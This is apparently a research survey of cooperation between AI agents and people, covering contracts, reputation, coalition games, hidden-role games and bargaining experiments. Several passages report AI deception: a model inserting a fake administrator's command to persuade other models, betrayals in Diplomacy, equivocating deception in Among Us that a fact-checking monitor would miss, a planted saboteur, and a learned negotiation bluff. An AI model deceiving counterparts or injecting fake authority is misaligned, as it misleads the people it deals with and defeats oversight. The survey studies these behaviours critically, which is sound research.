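On a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates), the models scored 7% without help and 80% with contracts. They scored 70% when they could let a neutral mediator play for them, and 59% when they played the same partner repeatedly. Access to a partner's record with other players helped less, raising the score to between 23% and 32%.

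*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) found that a contract's form matters too. In its game, two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares, spending a chip of the matching colour on each step. One has red chips and the other blue, so they often need each other's chips. When the players could only promise to spend chips on each other's later steps, they failed to do it 32% of the time on average, including times when a player had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

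Contracts written as code made these payments automatically and set a player's score to zero if that player could not pay. They raised the pair's joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with such a contract and 61% without one. When the contract was written in ordinary language and another model interpreted it each turn, both reached the goal in only 46% of games.

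The contracts in ordinary language covered about as many steps as the coded ones, an average of 1.3 of the two each player needed. But the models then made fewer additional trades, often giving the contract as their reason, and so relied on it for steps it did not cover.

Both experiments involved only language models and assumed that agreements would be enforced. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes how software could enforce an agreement between a person and somebody else's agent. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. A small program checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

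In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may spend up to €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels that an agreed AI model rates at least 7 out of 10. The software holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The agent then asks for a rating, and the hotel gets a 5, which is too low. The proof check also stops the agent when a fraudulent email tells it to send the passport to a stranger. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the software releases the fee, and the family can't withhold it.

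The family no longer has to trust the agent, but it must still trust the software, its description of what each action does, and the hotel ratings. The contract also has to say what the family wants, because enforcement can't fix a badly written one, as Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge. Under these terms, the agent could still choose a hotel rated 8 that pays a commission over a cheaper one rated 9.

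Financial penalties can discourage breaches that software can't prevent. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) points out that users of AI agents usually pay in advance and bear the risk if the work goes wrong. It proposes a standard for holding payments, taking deposits from providers and settling claims. If a provider can gain €100 by breaking an agreement and customers win half of their claims, the provider loses only €75 of a €150 deposit on average, so the deposit would have to exceed €200 to deter a breach.

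Pursuing a claim also takes time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming arbitrators and cancellation periods in advance, but warns that people can undo a deal only at human speed, so it also recommends that agents get explicit approval before making an irreversible or expensive commitment.

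## Reputation and how people treat machine partners

Contracts and deposits need somebody to enforce them. Two players who expect to meet again may not need an enforcer, because each can stop cooperating if the other cheats. In the earlier example of Austria and Italy, keeping the agreement was worthwhile if the chance of another round was at least one half, but that threshold depends on how much a player can gain by cheating.

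### When honesty pays

Suppose Austria and Italy each gain 2 points in every round in which they cooperate. In any round, Italy can break its word and gain 5 more, for a total of 7, but Austria will then never cooperate again and Italy will earn nothing in later rounds. If another round follows each time with probability *p*, honesty is worth

2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + … = 2/(1 − *p*)

to Italy. Honesty pays if this is at least 7, so *p* must be at least 5/7, or about 71%. At exactly 5/7, Italy can expect 2.5 more rounds on average. It would earn 5 points in them, the same as it would gain from the breach.

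*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) gives the general condition as *p* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the payoff from cheating a cooperative partner, *R* is the payoff when both cooperate, and *P* is the payoff when neither does. The threshold here is (7 − 2)/(7 − 0), or 5/7. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Italy expects Austria to cheat in every round, Italy should cheat too, however long the game lasts.

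This mechanism is called direct reciprocity because the player who was cheated retaliates. With reputation, other players retaliate too. Suppose the chance of another round with Austria is only one half, so Italy would gain 5 points from a breach and lose only the 2 points that its future with Austria is worth. If Italy has the same prospects with Russia and France, and both would also stop cooperating when they heard about the breach, Italy would lose 6 points instead. The threat works only if the news is accurate and the other players can recognise Italy.

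Never forgiving a breach is the strongest deterrent, but it means that accidental breaches also end cooperation. If each player misplays one round in twenty by accident, two players who never forgive will stop cooperating after about ten rounds on average. A shorter punishment can be enough to deter a deliberate breach. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and Austria refuses to cooperate for a fixed number of rounds after a breach, then starts again. Over three rounds, Italy loses 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or 4.9 points, slightly less than it gained from the breach. A fourth round raises the loss to 6.2, so Austria can safely forgive Italy after four rounds.

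### What Cicero's games leave out

Cicero played in an anonymous league, so a player it had betrayed could retaliate during that game but could not recognise it in the next one or warn anyone about it. Its results therefore show how well it did against people who could not look up its record. If it had played under a fixed name, players might have become more suspicious of it after a few betrayals. They might also have allied with it more readily if they had noticed that it kept most of its promises about moves.

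Most agents in this research also start each game with no memory of earlier ones, so they can't retaliate for past betrayals or benefit from having been honest before. But if one widely used model negotiates with thousands of people who share their experiences, a broken agreement by one copy could make people distrust all the others.

### An algorithm that learned to keep a partner

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tried to build an algorithm that could form lasting relationships with people. They first compared 25 existing algorithms in a wide range of repeated two-player games. The best was S++, which chooses from a set of ready-made strategies. Some of these aim for a particular division of the gains and punish a partner who departs from it. Another learns the best reply to whatever the partner does. S++ also keeps an aspiration level, which is its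 expected average payoff per round. It picks a strategy that could reach this level, follows it for several rounds, then moves the level towards what it earned.

S++ soon cooperated with copies of itself, but it and its human partners cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. The researchers then built S#, a version that could also send and understand messages from a fixed list, such as "Let's cooperate". S# announces the plan behind its current strategy and favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal.

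In the last of three studies, 66 volunteers played three games with each other and with S#, without knowing who their partner was. Messages between players doubled the share of rounds in which both cooperated, whether the pair was two people or a person and S#. Participants rated S# and human partners about equally for intelligence and clear intentions, and many thought S# was a person, even though it sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise.

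Two copies of S# cooperated more often than two people did. The copies rarely stopped cooperating once they had begun, while many people defected for a quick gain and almost always earned less as a result. People also broke some of their promises, whereas S# usually did what it had announced. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people could have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had been as loyal and honest. Like Cicero, S# based its messages on its plans, but it kept to each plan for longer.

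### The cost of being known as a machine

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people would still cooperate if they knew their partner was a machine. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, about half with another person and half with a bot running S++, the version without messages. Within each group, the researchers told about half the participants the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite.

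People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, counting both players who were told the truth about their partner and players who were misled. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which more than cancelled the bots' advantage. People cooperated more with a bot they took for a human than with a real human. When they knew the partner was a bot, they cooperated less than with a human for most of the game, and the gap closed only after many rounds, because cooperation between people declined.

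In the first round, people cooperated about equally with supposed bots and supposed humans. A significant gap appeared in the second round, whether or not the partner had cooperated in the first, and lasted for the rest of the game. The bot's learning may have helped to sustain the gap. When people cooperated less, the bot's aspiration level fell, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

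The researchers told another 190 people that they were playing a bot and that, according to the data, people did better if they treated it like a human, but this made almost no difference.

### Distrust or exploitation?

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to cheat, or because they don't mind cheating it. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues separated these explanations in nine experiments with almost 2,000 people. Participants played only once, so they had no future relationship with the partner to protect. The AI cooperated about as often as people had in the same game.

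The clearest evidence comes from the Trust game. The first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The second player has no reason for distrust, because the first has already cooperated. Among second players, 75% chose the equal split after a human had cooperated, but only 34% did after an AI had. Beforehand, 79% had expected the human to cooperate and 83% had expected the AI to.

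In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 participants from the American experiments. The table shows how often each group cooperated.

| Game | US, with human | US, with AI | Japan, with human | Japan, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
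| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% | Not tested | Not tested |

In Chicken, a player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, but both get nothing if both try it. In Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperative partner lowers your own score, but lowers the partner's even more. If people mainly wanted to beat machines, they should have defected more often against the AI than against humans in Stag Hunt too, but the small difference there was not significant. The results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are weaker evidence of exploitation than those for the Trust game, because they are significant in the one-sided tests that the researchers used but would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in two-sided tests.

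The Reciprocity game tests how people respond to kindness. A player makes the last move after their partner has taken a risk that could not bring the partner any extra gain. Players who then took everything felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI. This weaker guilt may also help explain why Diplomacy players told more lies to Cicero than to each other.

People in Japan treated human and AI partners much more alike than people in the United States did. Those who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. The Japanese data don't rule out a weaker tendency to exploit AI. Among people who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69% cooperated with humans and 61% with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Each country's sample came from a single online marketplace for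 paid tasks, so it may not represent the whole country.

### When the machine acts for a person

People can easily justify taking points from a program that has no use for money. Karpus and colleagues told some of their later participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. They may have found this easy to justify too, because the harm to an institution is remote.

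In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) let ChatGPT decide for a real participant, who received the resulting payoff. The main experiment had 2,905 participants and five games. People cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 56% of the time when a human made the partner's decision and 49% when ChatGPT made it. In the trust game, 74% of first players trusted a human and 62% trusted ChatGPT. Cooperation also fell in the stag hunt, from 76% to 70%.

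These drops are smaller than the American ones in the Trust game, perhaps because a person now bore the loss, though the studies differ in other ways. Participants gave separate answers for a human and an AI decision-maker, which may have drawn their attention to the difference. Unlike Karpus and colleagues' participants, they rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, so distrust probably contributed to the drops.

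When participants knew only that their partner might have handed the decision to ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did with a human. People used ChatGPT slightly more often when they could hide it (41% of decisions, compared with 38%). Letting users adjust ChatGPT to their own preferences did not make the other side less reluctant to cooperate with it.

People do not always penalise AI partners, even outside Japan. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), the most common response was to expect cooperation and to cooperate, whether partners were labelled human or AI. This response made up nearly half of the cases under each label.

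### Language models that can talk it over

Language models don't necessarily play repeated games as the calculation recommends. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Akata and colleagues, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), in which GPT-4 was unforgiving after a single defection and did not adjust when the chance of another round changed. An agent like this may cooperate when cheating would benefit it more, and may end a valuable relationship over one mistake. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), open-source models also failed to reproduce how people change their behaviour when they keep the same partner instead of switching. Several cooperated too much throughout, even when told to act like a human.

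Anwar and Georgalos tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, with human partners. Their 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they cooperated and 17 if they both defected. A player who defected against a cooperating partner earned 37, and the partner earned nothing. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, well above the 35% needed for cooperation to be in a player's interest. The researchers told participants when their partner was an AI, and reset its memory after each game.

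| Partner | Chat | How often participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 76% |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. GPT-5.2 started by cooperating in at least about nine out of ten games, with or without chat. When cooperation broke down in games without chat, the person had defected first 99.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 then often punished them for the rest of the game.

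The difference between 85% and 76% is less conclusive. It shrank to 3 percentage points in the last three games. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round but only 40 seconds with another person, to allow for delays in the AI's replies. And since no two people played each other without chat, the experiment can't show whether an AI partner is at a disadvantage when it can't talk.

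Players kept 94% to 98% of their promises to cooperate if their partner did, but in the games with repeated chat they carried out only half of their threats to punish. These counts include messages from GPT-5.2 as well as from people. Against a human, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move. Against GPT-5.2 with chat before every round, the most common strategy seemed to be unconditional cooperation. The two strategies look the same until somebody defects, so the evidence for this difference is limited. If the difference is real, a dishonest AI could exploit the trust it gained in conversation.

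### Does an AI partner have to break promises?

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The students had a new partner each round and exchanged messages with them before playing. GPT-4 played one of three characters: a cooperative one that tried to help its partner, a selfish one that looked after itself, and a fair one that balanced its own interest with the common interest while slightly favouring itself.

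Even when participants knew they were playing a machine, they cooperated with the fair agent about as much as with a human. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agent, and even less with the selfish one. The cooperative agent always kept its promises, while the fair one sometimes broke them. Participants rated the cooperative agent as more trustworthy than a human but still often took advantage of it, as Karpus and colleagues' American participants did in the Trust game.

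Across the three kinds of agent, human cooperation was highest when the agent broke an occasional promise and lowest when it broke many. This doesn't show that breaking promises earns cooperation, because the agents also differed in what they wrote and how they chose, and Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlations. The researchers suggest that people respond to a partner who is willing to cooperate but won't tolerate exploitation.

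An agent can do that without breaking its word if it promises only conditional cooperation. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2 usually offered to cooperate for as long as the other player did, and it mostly kept to that rule.

### Whether a machine should say what it is

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues present an argument for letting some bots hide that they are bots. A caller who distrusts an automated help desk may wait for a person even though the bot could solve the problem sooner. The researchers compare a hidden bot to orchestra auditions behind a screen, where the jury can't see the musicians and so can't act on a prejudice about them.

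But the jury knows about the screen and has agreed to it, while someone talking to a hidden bot may think it is human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept that the people a bot deals with should decide whether it may deceive them. The bot can't ask for permission at the time, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance on when bots may deceive them, and the researchers leave open whether such a policy could be ethical.

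Hiding the use of bots could also damage trust between people. Karpus and colleagues warn that people who can't tell whether they are dealing with a machine might start to exploit humans as well. Dvorak and colleagues saw no such effect when participants were unsure, but each person took part in only one experiment, and habits may take longer to change.

Reputation is another reason to disclose that a player is a bot. People who think a bot is human learn nothing from its good conduct about whether to trust the next bot. If they find out later, they may distrust both bots and strangers more. Disclosure therefore seems the better policy, even if people cooperate somewhat less at first.

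The loss of cooperation also depends on how the agent is designed. Telling people to treat the bot like a human didn't reduce the loss, and neither did matching an AI to its user's preferences. The more promising approach is for an agent to say what it is, explain how it will respond to cooperation and defection, and then do so. A lasting name and a record of kept and broken promises could also help by giving people evidence before the first round. Participants in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment had no such record and started every game with an unfamiliar partner, although every partner was the same model.

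## Coalitions among several players

In most of the repeated games above, a player had one partner and could only keep the agreement or break it. With three or more players, a partner can also leave for a better offer. Coalitions form because weak players can together beat a strong one. If Turkey holds 12 supply centres in Diplomacy while Austria and Russia hold 8 each, neither can stop Turkey on its own, but together they have 16 units. Success then strains their alliance. If Austria ends up with 14 centres, Russia with 10 and Turkey with 4, Russia has more to fear from Austria than from Turkey, which is now a useful ally.

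### Why no division is safe

Suppose Austria, Italy and Russia have 100 points to divide, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. Austria and Italy agree on 50 each. Russia, left with nothing, offers Italy 60 and keeps 40, so both do better. Austria now has nothing and offers Russia 50. Russia accepts, Italy is left out, and the bidding can start again.

An equal split is no safer, because any two players can drop the third and take 50 each instead of 33. Every division can be overturned this way, because at least one player must get some points, say *x*. The other two together get 100 − *x*, so they can take the whole 100 and share the extra *x*.

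The core is the set of divisions that no group of players can improve on by itself, and in this game it is empty. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts the core with the Shapley value, which gives each player their average contribution. Each player here would get a third, which seems fair, but nothing forces them to accept that division.

A larger prize for staying together can help keep a coalition of three stable. No pair has a reason to leave if every pair gets at least the 100 points it could take alone. The three pairs' shares must then add up to at least 300, which counts each player twice, so the total prize must be at least 150. In an example from *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026), any pair can earn 10 and all three together can earn 12. The three would need 15 to be stable, and if only two cooperate, the group loses nearly 17% of what it could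 have earned.

The outcome is very different if one player is indispensable. Suppose every winning pair must include Italy. Austria and Russia then have to bid against each other for Italy's help, and the only stable division gives Italy all 100 points. The Shapley value would give Italy 67 and the others 17 each. A player can therefore contribute a good deal and still have no bargaining power, because someone else could take their place.

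### How people divide the prize

People do reach agreements in such games, partly because they find it hard to tell who is in a weak position. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), Agranov, Ali and colleagues had groups of three students divide a prize by majority vote. If a proposal failed, another player could make one, for up to three rounds. If every proposal failed, each player received a fallback payment.

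Suppose the prize is 100, the fallbacks are 20 for Alice, 30 for Bob and 40 for Carol, and they propose in that order. In the third round, Carol needs one vote. Alice has the lowest fallback, so Carol would offer her 20 and keep 80. In the second round, Bob could also win Alice's vote with 20, leaving Carol with nothing. Carol should therefore accept almost any offer in the first round, even though she has the highest fallback, and Alice can keep nearly the whole prize.

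Few people play this way. In one-round games at Caltech, proposers who made a deal with only one partner kept 77% of the prize on average, and 9% of these deals were equal splits. In three-round games, proposers who chose the weaker partner kept just over half, and 62% of those deals were equal. Voters cared more about fairness in the longer games, so an equal offer was close to the best a proposer could make. An agent that correctly calculated Carol's weakness and offered her 1 point would probably lose her vote.

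Players mostly shared equally only with their coalition partners. Even in the three-round games, 77% of the Caltech students' proposals gave the third player little or nothing.

### Why learning agents fail to team up

Agents that learn only from their own rewards may never form a coalition. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a game called Odd One Out. Three players, here called Austria, Russia and Turkey, each choose left or right. A player who chooses differently from the other two wins the prize of 1, and if all three choose the same, they share it. Suppose Turkey always chooses left. The table shows what Austria and Russia earn, with Austria's share first.

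| | Russia chooses left | Russia chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Austria chooses left | 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
| Austria chooses right | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

For each of the two players, choosing "right" is never worse and is sometimes better, but if both choose it, Turkey wins everything. They could earn an average of 1/2 each by taking turns, but each would have to trust the other to give up the next round. Hughes and colleagues' agents learned to always choose "right" and earned nothing.

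The researchers call this an alliance dilemma. Once the third player's policy is fixed, the other two would gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to defect or afraid that the other will. The researchers randomly generated 1,000 three-player games with two actions per player, and 54% contained an alliance dilemma. They addressed the problem by letting agents sign contracts, the approach Kramár and colleagues later used in Diplomacy.

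### Alliance signals without words

Players who can neither talk nor sign contracts have to propose an alliance through their moves. Diplodocus did this successfully as Italy in a game that Markus Zijlstra, who played Austria, recalled for Dharna and colleagues. Players without messages often treat entering a home centre as an act of war, yet Diplodocus won Zijlstra back with useless support orders before attacking him. The fleets it built may have helped, since they can't reach inland cities such as Vienna and so look less threatening than armies.

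A friendly move seems more convincing than a promise because a unit that supports a neighbour can do nothing else that turn. But the move is evidence of loyalty only if a traitor would not make the same sacrifice. Suppose three wasted support orders lower Italy's expected score by 0.006, a lasting alliance is worth 0.03, and an attack on an unguarded Austria is worth 0.05. Italy would then give the support whether it was loyal or treacherous. A larger sacrifice wouldn't help, since a treacherous Italy has more to gain and would accept a greater loss. A better signal would take away the means of attack, for example by sending the army on the border to the other side of the map.

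When playing Germany, usually a land power, Diplodocus sometimes built mainly fleets and sent them against Scandinavia. This left its western border weak, so the plan depended on France not attacking. The fleets were also a signal to France. Most French players held back, Zijlstra says, because they didn't see a Germany with fleets as a threat. Diplodocus had in effect chosen France as its ally and risked the game on that choice, whereas experienced people learn to wait and see who seems friendly. Zijlstra thinks they might score better on average by copying Diplodocus, but he uses only a milder version himself because he hates the idea of throwing away a good game.

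These stories are one expert's recollections, and they don't show whether Diplodocus, playing Italy, planned its attack while it was giving support or decided on it later. Either way, its moves gave Zijlstra a false sense of safety without any messages.

### Growth and goodwill among language models

Duffy and colleagues measured how alliances between language models changed as one power grew. After each round of talks, every model rated the other powers on a five-point scale from enemy (−2) to ally (+2). As a power gained centres, it increasingly rated everyone else as an enemy, while the others' ratings of it stayed more neutral.

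This does not quite match the nervousness one would expect from weaker allies. The models were instructed to capture 18 centres, so a leading power had good reason to see every remaining power as a target. Its neighbours may have worried too little, because a leader is easiest to stop while the others can still join forces against it.

OpenAI's o3 was unusual in keeping good relations with the other players while it built a large army. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The score counted years survived, supply centres held and any years saved by winning early. o3 beat the more aggressive Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points when players could exchange messages (*p* = 0.79), and by 3.1 points when they could not (*p* = 0.021).

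Duffy and colleagues suggest that goodwill held o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. That would be encouraging in a partner, but the evidence for it is thin. By a rough calculation from the published *p*-values, the two leads differ by less than one standard error, so the change could easily be chance. If the change is real, it may instead be because Kimi-K2 gained more from talking.

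Kimi-K2 treated weak and strong players differently in two games the researchers describe. In the game mentioned earlier, it threatened and then invaded Italy, which was played by a weak opponent, Devstral-Small. In the other, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. When o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, Kimi-K2 agreed, although it could still have defended itself. Russia took the city and went on to attack Ankara. By autumn 1905 Turkey had lost its last centre, and Kimi-K2 used its final messages to pass Russia information about Italy.

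### Persuading a hostile coalition

Duffy and colleagues staged a position to test whether an isolated player can win over hostile powers by talking to them. Turkey had four supply centres, and all the other powers rated it as an enemy. The researchers told the model playing Turkey which method of persuasion to use, ran one round of talks, and counted a success whenever another power raised its rating of Turkey at all. They repeated this 20 times for each combination of method and persuading model.

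Lies and apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to empathy or fairness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models. The researchers also let Turkey insert a fake administrator's command into its messages, which shifted ratings more than twice as far as the best ordinary method.

All the targets were copies of one small model, Mistral Small, so the results may not hold for stronger models, let alone people. The label "sincere apology" also overstates the apologies' sincerity, because the researchers told the persuader to apologise. The test measured only ratings, so a power that changed its rating of Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" might still have attacked it on the next turn.

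### How people and models talk to allies

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied the messages from 4,000 online games between people. They used a language model to label eight tactics in the messages, then compared each player's use of them with the number of centres the player gained in the same game year. The table shows five of the tactics. The last column comes from a regression that also accounts for how much the player wrote.

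| Tactic | Correlation with centres gained | Coefficient in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Sharing information about others | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reassuring the other player | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

All eight tactics initially correlated with success, partly because successful players wrote more messages of every kind. Once the researchers controlled for this, discussing moves and building rapport still had clearly positive coefficients, but the other three tactics in the table did not. Even these results don't show that a tactic causes success, because players who are already winning have more attacks to coordinate and more players who want to be friends with them.

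The researchers then had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write replies in 1,000 situations from these games. The models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. They often expressed rapport in stock phrases about continuing to work together, while people joked, teased and admitted being undecided. The model that differed most from people had been trained mainly for mathematical and coding reasoning.

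Further training on 18,420 messages from people who were gaining centres brought the models closer to human style, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. Li and colleagues did not test whether this helped the models win. It might not help much, since the two tactics the models lacked most, reassurance and personal thoughts, are among those with negative coefficients. A more human style could also make a dishonest agent harder to recognise, because reassurance is as useful to a player planning an attack as to a loyal ally.

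### Allies who may be secret enemies

Diplomacy players know which country each rival controls, but in hidden-role games such as Mafia, the majority has to cooperate without knowing who belongs to it. A few players secretly belong to the mafia and kill someone each night. By day, everyone discusses who the killers are and votes to remove a suspect.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 games of Mafia among copies of GPT-4o with 28 games among people. They gave the transcripts to GPT-4 Turbo and asked it to name the two mafia members. It correctly named at least one in 52.3% of its attempts on the models' games and 58.6% on the human games. Random guesses would have succeeded about 38% and 40% of the time, respectively.

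Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived better than people, but the evidence is weak. They ran the detector on each game several times, stopping at a different day each time, so the 111 attempts on the models' games are not independent. The result reversed on the fourth day, though that comparison included only nine model games and eight human ones. The models also wrote about 110 words per message and people about six, so the detector was applied to very different kinds of conversation. And because the detector is itself a model, its failure to spot the mafia doesn't show that human players would have failed too.

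Among Us has a similar structure. Crewmates complete tasks on a map while impostors secretly kill them, and the survivors meet to vote out suspects. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games with Llama 3.2 playing every role. Of the utterances they counted as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocations, such as a player saying they were nearby but didn't really see anything. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods, so a monitor that checked statements against the facts would have missed nearly all the deception.

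Evasive talk was more common in games where the players voted out more people, which the researchers attribute to growing suspicion. Such games may also have had more meetings, and so more chances to be evasive. Neither deception nor the amount of discussion predicted who won. The crew won more often when its discussions led to votes that removed somebody. These results come from a single model family, and others may lie more readily or skilfully.

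### Who pays for the deal

Whether a coalition is good depends on where its gains come from. When the prize is fixed, as in the division of 100 points, everything the partners gain comes from the player they leave out. That can still be justified if the outsider was about to take everything, as Turkey might have been in the first example. Bidders who agree to keep prices low in an auction don't have that justification, and they gain at the seller's expense. When cooperation creates something new, a coalition can benefit its members without harming anyone else.

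A coalition can also leave its own members worse off. The ceasefire with Russia may have looked better than war when Kimi-K2 agreed to it, but it helped Russia eliminate Kimi-K2. A fair test of a coalition would compare what all affected players, members or not, have at the end with what they would have had without the deal.

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), six language-model agents negotiated over a project such as an airport. Each had secret scores for the options and a minimum score it would accept. A deal passed if it met the minimum of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and its funder. GPT-4 agents reached such a deal in 81% of games. The deal satisfied all six parties in 33% of games and left one party below its minimum in 48%.

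The agents may have taken the sixth party into account. About 41% of the deals GPT-4 reached satisfied everyone, compared with 12 of the 55 deals that could pass (22%). In another version, the researchers told one agent to sabotage the talks by isolating a particular party. That party scored lower in the final deal, and the attack worked best when the saboteur's goals matched those of the proposer and the funder. These results come from old models and only 20 games per setting. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) also cites an attempt to reproduce the benchmark and warns that such results can depend on the model and set-up.

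Smaller parties may fare badly even without a saboteur. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) reports that on PoliCon, a benchmark based on 2,225 European Parliament records, models drafting a consensus text tended to favour the dominant parties' positions unless instructed otherwise. *M3-BENCH* (2026) records signs of collusion during play, including side deals, how stable cartels are and whether anyone reports them.

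Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* that there is still no standard test for coalition bargaining. Their benchmark, based partly on a climate negotiation exercise, has players make binding commitments in pairs, one deal at a time. It scores a method by the players' total gain compared with no negotiation. A set of deals that gives two countries 10 points each and leaves a third 8 points worse off would therefore score 12, and beat one that gives all three countries 3 points each. Benac and colleagues mention that players could instead aim to maximise the smallest payoff. If the benchmark scored methods that way, the second set of deals would win.

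## Bargaining with language models

Even when only two players make a deal, their total score may not show that one of them lost. Researchers who test bargaining agents therefore use several measures, but most of these can fail to show when the other side loses.

### What counts as a good deal

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a player's surplus as what the deal is worth to them minus what their fallback is worth. The total pie is the sum of the two players' surpluses, and a player's pie share is their part of that total.

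Suppose Ann and Ben are moving out of a flat and jointly own a sofa and a desk. The sofa is worth $100 to Ann and the desk $20, while each is worth $60 to Ben. Neither knows how much the other values the items. If they can't agree, they will toss a coin for the sofa and the loser will take the desk. The coin toss is worth $60 on average to each of them.

They would do better if Ann took the sofa, Ben took the desk, and Ann paid him something. The items would then be worth $160 to them in total instead of $120, so the pie is $40. If both reveal their values, they can agree on a payment of $20 and gain $20 each.

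Now suppose only Ann is honest. Ben can work out that she gains from any payment below $40. He says the sofa is worth $95 to him and the desk only $25, and asks for $36. By his figures, he would end up with $61, just $1 more than he could expect from the coin toss. Ann would gain $4, so she may think she has the better side of the deal.

| Outcome | Ann's surplus | Ben's surplus | Total pie |
|---|---|---|---|
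| Coin toss | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Both are honest, Ann pays $20 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Only Ann is honest, she pays $36 | $4 | $36 | $40 |

Ann's honesty made the deal possible but also let Ben take 90% of the gain. The outcome would still score well on most measures, because the two reached a deal, the total gain is as large as it can be, and Ann would probably call the deal fair and trade with Ben again. Her share of the gain shows the imbalance, but calculating it requires knowing Ben's true values. Researchers know these values because they assign them, whereas in ordinary life only Ben would know them.

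The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, is also a weak measure because an agent can reach 100% by accepting everything, including deals worse than its fallback. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) therefore gives such deals a payoff of minus infinity. Zhu and colleagues tested whether models would walk away when no deal could benefit both sides, and excluded models that did not reliably do so.

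### Agents that learned to feign interest

An early example of these measures conflicting is a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which two players divide books, hats and balls. They first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, but it compromised too easily. They then used reinforcement learning to make it pursue its own score. Its partner was a fixed copy of the imitator, because when both sides kept learning, their messages stopped resembling human language. They also had the agent plan by drafting ten possible replies, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the reply with the best average score.

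Lewis and colleagues print a conversation in which only the two hats were worth anything to the agent, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it gave up the four books, which were worthless to it, and kept the hats. It scored 10 and the human 6. No other division would have given the two a higher total, so the bluff cannot be detected from the joint score. A model trained to imitate people would rarely have written such a bluff, because the people it learned from were mostly honest, but an agent that picks messages by their expected score has no such habit.

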